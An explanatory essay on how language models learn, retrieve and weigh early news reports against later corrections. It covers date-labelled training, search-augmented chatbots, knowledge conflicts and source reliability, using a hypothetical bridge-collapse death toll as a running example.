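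The signal persisted when the researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The results on repetition are more troubling for crisis reporting. When the model trained on an old group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction. The model might therefore represent an error that somebody repeats years later as new, and one with hundreds of early copies as newer than it is.

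The experiment also included no conflicting claims, because each alias belonged to one group and had one set of facts. It shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose between two claims. The information also came from the order of training, since the classifier did no better than chance when the researchers mixed the groups from the start. Developers normally shuffle the pretraining corpus, which would remove this clue to whether a report or its correction came first.

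### Labelling documents with their dates

Date labels added to the training text show when each passage was written. Dhingra and colleagues introduced them to address a problem they called averaging. A corpus may contain some sentences that put the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers and others that put him at the Lakers, and a model that ignores dates may end up with low confidence in both.

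T5, a model that fills in blanks, was trained further on news articles from 2010 to 2018. One version was trained on articles without dates, another on articles with the year at the start of each text, and the third was a set of nine models, each trained on a single year. All were tested on facts that change over time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2012 or 2019. The scores, out of 100, measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one.

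| Training | Facts from 2010–18 | Facts from 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year label on every text | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The labels improved the score by 1.5 points for the years in the training data and by 2.4 points for the two years after them. They also reduced the training needed to update the model. Dhingra and colleagues could add new articles to the labelled model in a thirtieth of the steps that retraining from scratch took, with similar results and no loss of older knowledge.

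In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) separated the periods more strictly. They divided 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into six two-year slices from 2013 to 2024 and trained a 480-million-parameter model on each. When a question comes with a date, the system excludes every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. On 10,063 questions about changing facts, this reduced errors that relied on later knowledge by up to 15 per cent. On eight general benchmarks, however, the best combination averaged 49.6 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent for a single model trained on all the text. Faro and colleagues dated documents by crawl date and acknowledge that each slice may contain older text.

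Both studies measured facts that changed, and their designs suit corrections poorly. *TiMoE* excludes models trained on data from after a question's date and keeps the earlier ones. A question dated today therefore uses all six models, including any that learned the wrong toll, while a question dated to the collapse would exclude a model that had learned the right toll from later data.

The periods are also long compared with the delay before most corrections. If the bridge were equally likely to collapse on any day of the year, a correction 200 days later would have the same year label as the first reports about 45 per cent of the time, and fall into the same two-year slice about 73 per cent of the time. A correction three days later would have the same year label 99 per cent of the time. Labels with the full date would avoid this, but Dhingra and colleagues left anything finer than years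 for later work.

With exact labels on Ronaldo's clubs, a model can learn that each answer belongs to its own year. If it treats the death toll the same way, it learns that twelve people had died as of June and seven as of the following January, which is impossible for a single collapse. To answer well, it would have to learn that for some facts the later figure replaces the earlier one for all dates, and neither study tested whether labels teach that.

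### A test with real corrections

Two existing resources would make such a test easier. *When to Review* (2026) built training sets for small Llama models from pairs of Wikipedia snapshots. The researchers aligned the two versions of each article sentence by sentence, kept the inserted sentences and the new versions of revised ones, and used separate questions about old and new content. These revisions mix corrected errors with ordinary updates. If someone sorted them, the same method could measure how well a model learns each kind.

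The other is ChronoGPT, which *Wieszcz-XIX* describes as a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. Its makers wanted to keep later information out of forecasting tests. Asking the 2020 to 2024 versions how COVID-19 spreads could show whether the answer changed as later text accumulated, and how long any change took.

To test recency weighting itself, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same dated news, once with the weights and once without, and ask both versions about facts that the first reports got wrong. They would need to group those facts by how long the correction took, because the half-life formula predicts a clear benefit for corrections that took months and almost none for those that took days.

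## Looking up the answer instead of recalling it

Unlike deduplication and recency weighting, retrieval doesn't change what a model learns, but lets it look up the answer instead. Many assistants now search the web when users ask about news. If this always worked, a skewed corpus would matter much less, because users would rarely see what the model had learned from it.

Language models often fail to recall corrections. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), models answering from memory identified only 12 to 18 per cent of high-profile scientific articles that had been retracted. They wrongly reported a retraction for 0.1 per cent of other articles. A search should find many of the retractions they missed.

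But an assistant first has to run the search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites an earlier finding that four models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of the questions that required a search. On the remaining questions, users got whatever the model recalled.

### How supplied text competes with a learned answer

When a model receives a search result, its parameters stay the same, so the retrieved page and the association learned in training both affect the answer.

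Walters and colleagues tested this with 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as footballers' clubs and company executives. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, got 23.3 per cent of open questions right. With search, Luna and six open-weight configurations got between 85.8 and 95.4 per cent right, not counting questions they declined to answer.

Models often answered from snippets, the short extracts on a search results page, without opening the pages. These answers were outdated 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model opened a page and cited it. In August 2026 the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna searched once, opened no pages and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

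Putting the right page in the prompt removed most of these errors in two of the three models tested. On 50 claims about sport, a Gemma model endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8.

The researchers estimated how strongly three models favoured a footballer's old and new clubs at each layer, to see what happens when a model has the page and still answers incorrectly. When Qwen3-8B answered correctly, it came to favour the new club in the upper layers and continued to do so through the final layer. When it answered incorrectly, it favoured the new club at first but switched to the old one in the final layers, so the page had influenced the computation without changing the answer. However, these prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the preference for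 the old club could have come from the input as well as from anything the model had learned.

### Facts that are harder to update

Language models accept supplied text more readily for some facts than for others. In their DYNAMICQA study, Marjanović and colleagues gave three chat models short Wikipedia passages containing an answer. For static and temporal facts, they also supplied versions with the answer replaced by a similar but false one. They called a model "persuaded" if it gave the passage's answer only after receiving the passage, and "stubborn" if it kept its earlier answer despite the passage.

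| Model | Persuaded, static facts | Persuaded, temporal facts | Stubborn, static facts | Stubborn, temporal facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

All three models adopted the supplied answer less often for facts that editors had changed several times, and a revised death toll is that kind of fact. If some training documents gave the bridge toll as twelve and others gave it as seven, one retrieved article giving seven may not be enough to change a model's answer. The result also suggests that a retrieved article could more easily correct an error that nothing in the training data contradicts.

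The reason for this pattern is less certain. Of the factors tested on Llama-2, the number of edits correlated most strongly with how much a passage changed the answers, at −0.27. Semantic entropy, the study's measure of internal conflict, had almost no correlation, at 0.003, so facts with many edits may resist new text for some reason other than conflicting training documents. Marjanović and colleagues also expect the effect to be weaker in models larger than the three they tested.

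### Six chatbots on the day's news

A model hasn't learned the facts of an event that happened after its training cutoff, so its answer depends mainly on the search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on such events for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six regional BBC services in different languages and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 five-option questions for each service. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the author of a quotation. All six chatbots could search the web, and together they gave 12,600 answers to 2,100 questions.

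| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Average accuracy was 88.1 per cent. In a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the answer options were removed. Turning search off lowered accuracy on the American and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 points.

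Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 per cent of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant content, and in another 32.7 per cent it had found a source on the same subject with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives an example of the second cause. BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10.

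Only 123 errors, about 1 per cent of all answers, came from a model overriding what it had retrieved. This is encouraging, but the questions concerned news too recent for the models to have learned, so the test could hardly have produced many such errors. The result is weak evidence of how models would handle an old story if they had firmly learned a mistake about it.

The audit also treated the BBC article as the correct answer. If an early BBC report had given a wrong casualty count, a chatbot would have scored a point for repeating it and lost one for finding a better figure. The scores therefore measure how well chatbots find that day's news reports, which during a crisis are the first wave of coverage.

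Users can also repeat errors from early reports in their questions, for example by asking why twelve people died in the bridge collapse. Suzgun and colleagues tested the effect of false premises by altering one detail in each of 100 questions and putting them to four of the chatbots. Accuracy fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time.

For harder questions, conflicting evidence may be a bigger problem than failing to find the right source. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, retested models on questions they had failed, first with only the pages that contained the answer and then with other pages mixed in. If a model passed the first retest but failed the second, the other pages had misled it. For the strongest models, this caused more trouble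 than failed searches did. GPT-5.4 had the best score on the whole set, 70.1 per cent.

Most of the audit's questions required one detail from one article, while those used by Hu and colleagues often required combining information from several pages. Some of the latter came from a dataset whose makers had revised each question until leading models failed to answer it correctly. A question about a disputed death toll falls between these two kinds, since the answer is a single number but different pages give different figures.

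### When the same claim appears twice

Search results can be as lopsided as a training corpus. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of repetition within a prompt. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, and each was labelled with an invented source's name. The researchers measured how the source names changed the probability of each answer.

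With one table on each side, most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against a social media claim that appeared twice, in three arrangements:

| Social media claim | Average shift caused by the second mention |
|---|---|
| Same user, table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, a table each | 33.9 points |
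| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user without repeating the table had much less effect, so the models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Search results that include several copies of one wire story would repeat text in the same way.

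Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Fine-tuning worked better. Training a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and prompting it to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79 per cent, including on types of source not in its training examples.

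Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates from the input would also have worked in their experiment, but is harder with real search results. Deduplication would face the same problems there as in a training corpus. The experiment also made models choose immediately, without reasoning through the conflict. In a follow-up, models could decline to answer, but most rarely did.

### Reliable sources and recent ones

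Repetition would do less harm if models consistently discounted weak sources. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented crimes, natural disasters and government agencies. They wrote each in the style of a particular source, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled it with a matching web address. In the prompts, they warned the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

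In one task, the only document that answered the question was untrustworthy, and the rest were irrelevant. The right response was to decline to answer. OpenAI's o3 repeated the dubious claim at least 99 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated it 37 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the type of source.

Models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. o3 gave a wrong answer or none in at most 8 per cent of cases for 11 of the 12 pairings of sources, and in 28 per cent for the twelfth. GPT-4o, which does not reason step by step before answering, did so in 10 to 34 per cent of cases. This suggests that a rumour in breaking news is most dangerous before any reliable source has addressed it.

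Writing a summary from both documents was harder. The unreliable document influenced between 41 and 87 per cent of o3's summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes labelled a source as fiction in its reasoning and then used it anyway. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

When one agency publishes both the mistake and the correction, the date is a better clue than the source to which figure is right, and models seem to use dates. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models with up to 14 billion parameters a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions. In one set of 2,000 cases, the more recent source was always right. In another, one source carried a sign of unreliability, such as a note about corrupted data or missing values, and the other was right. The models followed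 the more recent source more consistently than they followed the more reliable one.

That should favour corrections, but the models also gave more weight to whichever source came later in the prompt. The order in which the system pastes in two articles about the bridge could therefore change the answer. The test used artificial risk scores, not news.

A model that trusts the newest document can also get the answer wrong. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier sets of test questions, the newest document was nearly always the right one, so a model could score well by choosing it. Their own controlled test includes outdated claims that an unreliable site has republished under a new date. An anniversary article based on old clippings would mislead a model in the same way.

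### What a search can find, and when

If every article published on the day of a bridge collapse wrongly gives the death toll as twelve, a chatbot with perfect search and no learned error would still repeat that figure. A model trained before the collapse won't have learned the early error, but it can retrieve it within hours of the event.

After 200 days, retrieval can find the correction even if the model's training ended on the day of the collapse, whereas no change to the training data could supply it. Whether the correction prevails depends on which documents the search engine returns. If it returned ten of the 1,000 documents at random, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one gave the toll as seven, but less than a 1 per cent chance that most of them did. Without the wire copies, the chance that most gave seven would rise to about 18 per cent. Real search engines may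 do much better because they rank pages by relevance, date and reputation.

Until a correction appears, the safest response may be to say that the figure could change. In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher and colleagues tested whether a model can tell when to give that warning. They first had models predict which sentences in an early version of an article would later get a factual update. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the sentences that change and raises few false alarms. GPT-4 scored 15.4 out of 100, a smaller model trained for the task scored 25.4, and a former journalist scored 41.2.

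They then gave GPT-4 sentences from outdated articles and asked questions about them. One sentence said the White House was on lockdown, and the question was whether people could visit right now. GPT-4 should have declined to answer if the old sentence did not contain the answer or if the revised article contradicted it.

| What GPT-4 was told | Declined, change unlikely | Declined, change likely | Right decision, change likely |
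|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 38.8% |
| Some information may be outdated | 30.0% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| Predicted chance of an update | 10.6% | 95.9% | 67.1% |
| Whether the fact really changed | 12.4% | 94.1% | 66.5% |

Any warning was much better than none. The predictions worked only slightly better than a general warning where change was likely, but they made GPT-4 decline far less often where change was unlikely. Not all of those refusals were mistakes, because GPT-4 answered everything when it had no warning, and in the "change unlikely" group it was right to do so only 55.9 per cent of the time. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 wrote the questions and graded the answers.

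If asked about the bridge on the first day, a system like this could reply that reports put the toll at twelve and that the number may change. It would have to give the same warning about an early toll that was accurate, because nothing in the article shows which figures will later be revised.
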